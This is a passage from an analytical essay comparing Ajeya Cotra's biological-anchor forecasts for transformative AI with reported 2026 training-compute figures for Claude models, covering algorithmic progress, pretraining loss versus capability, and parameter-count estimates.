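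If a year's progress at the old rate was worth about a tenfold increase in effective compute, two years at nearly double speed would add almost two orders of magnitude beyond the old trend. The error in algorithmic progress adds up to about 2.2 orders of magnitude over six years, so the speed-up and the error could be of similar size. They may also overlap, since reinforcement learning is an algorithmic advance. The speed-up includes both better training and longer thinking, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

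By 2022, Cotra had brought her median forecast for transformative AI forward to about 2040, according to Alexander, who guesses that it is even earlier today. Small reasoning models could not have influenced the change by 2022, because the first reasoning models came two years later.

### Frontier models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train. That total includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there pointed out that, because Kaplan said only "most", the largest Claude models may have used more.

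That $10^{26}$ FLOP is a hundred times less than the median of the lifetime anchor, the lowest of Cotra's hypotheses, and 30 million times less than the genome anchor's median. But her medians assume 2020 algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about $7 \times 10^{28}$ in 2020, which is above the lifetime anchor's median but still 40,000 times below the genome anchor's. If models like these prove transformative, the genome anchor will have greatly overestimated the computation required, even if a small model can eventually do the same work.

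Kaplan's data also show how much a model can improve after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either and scores 137. Large models have therefore improved a lot without better pretraining, much as the small ones did.

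Anthropic does not publish parameter counts, but $10^{26}$ FLOP of training compute limits them. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 900 billion active parameters. With the same compute, training on more tokens would mean a smaller model, while a mixture of experts could store several times as many parameters as it uses for each token. The 900 billion figure is about 1/300 of the 300 trillion that Cotra expected of an ordinary network with brain-like computation and about 1,200 times the genome's 750 million, so it lies roughly halfway between them on a logarithmic scale.
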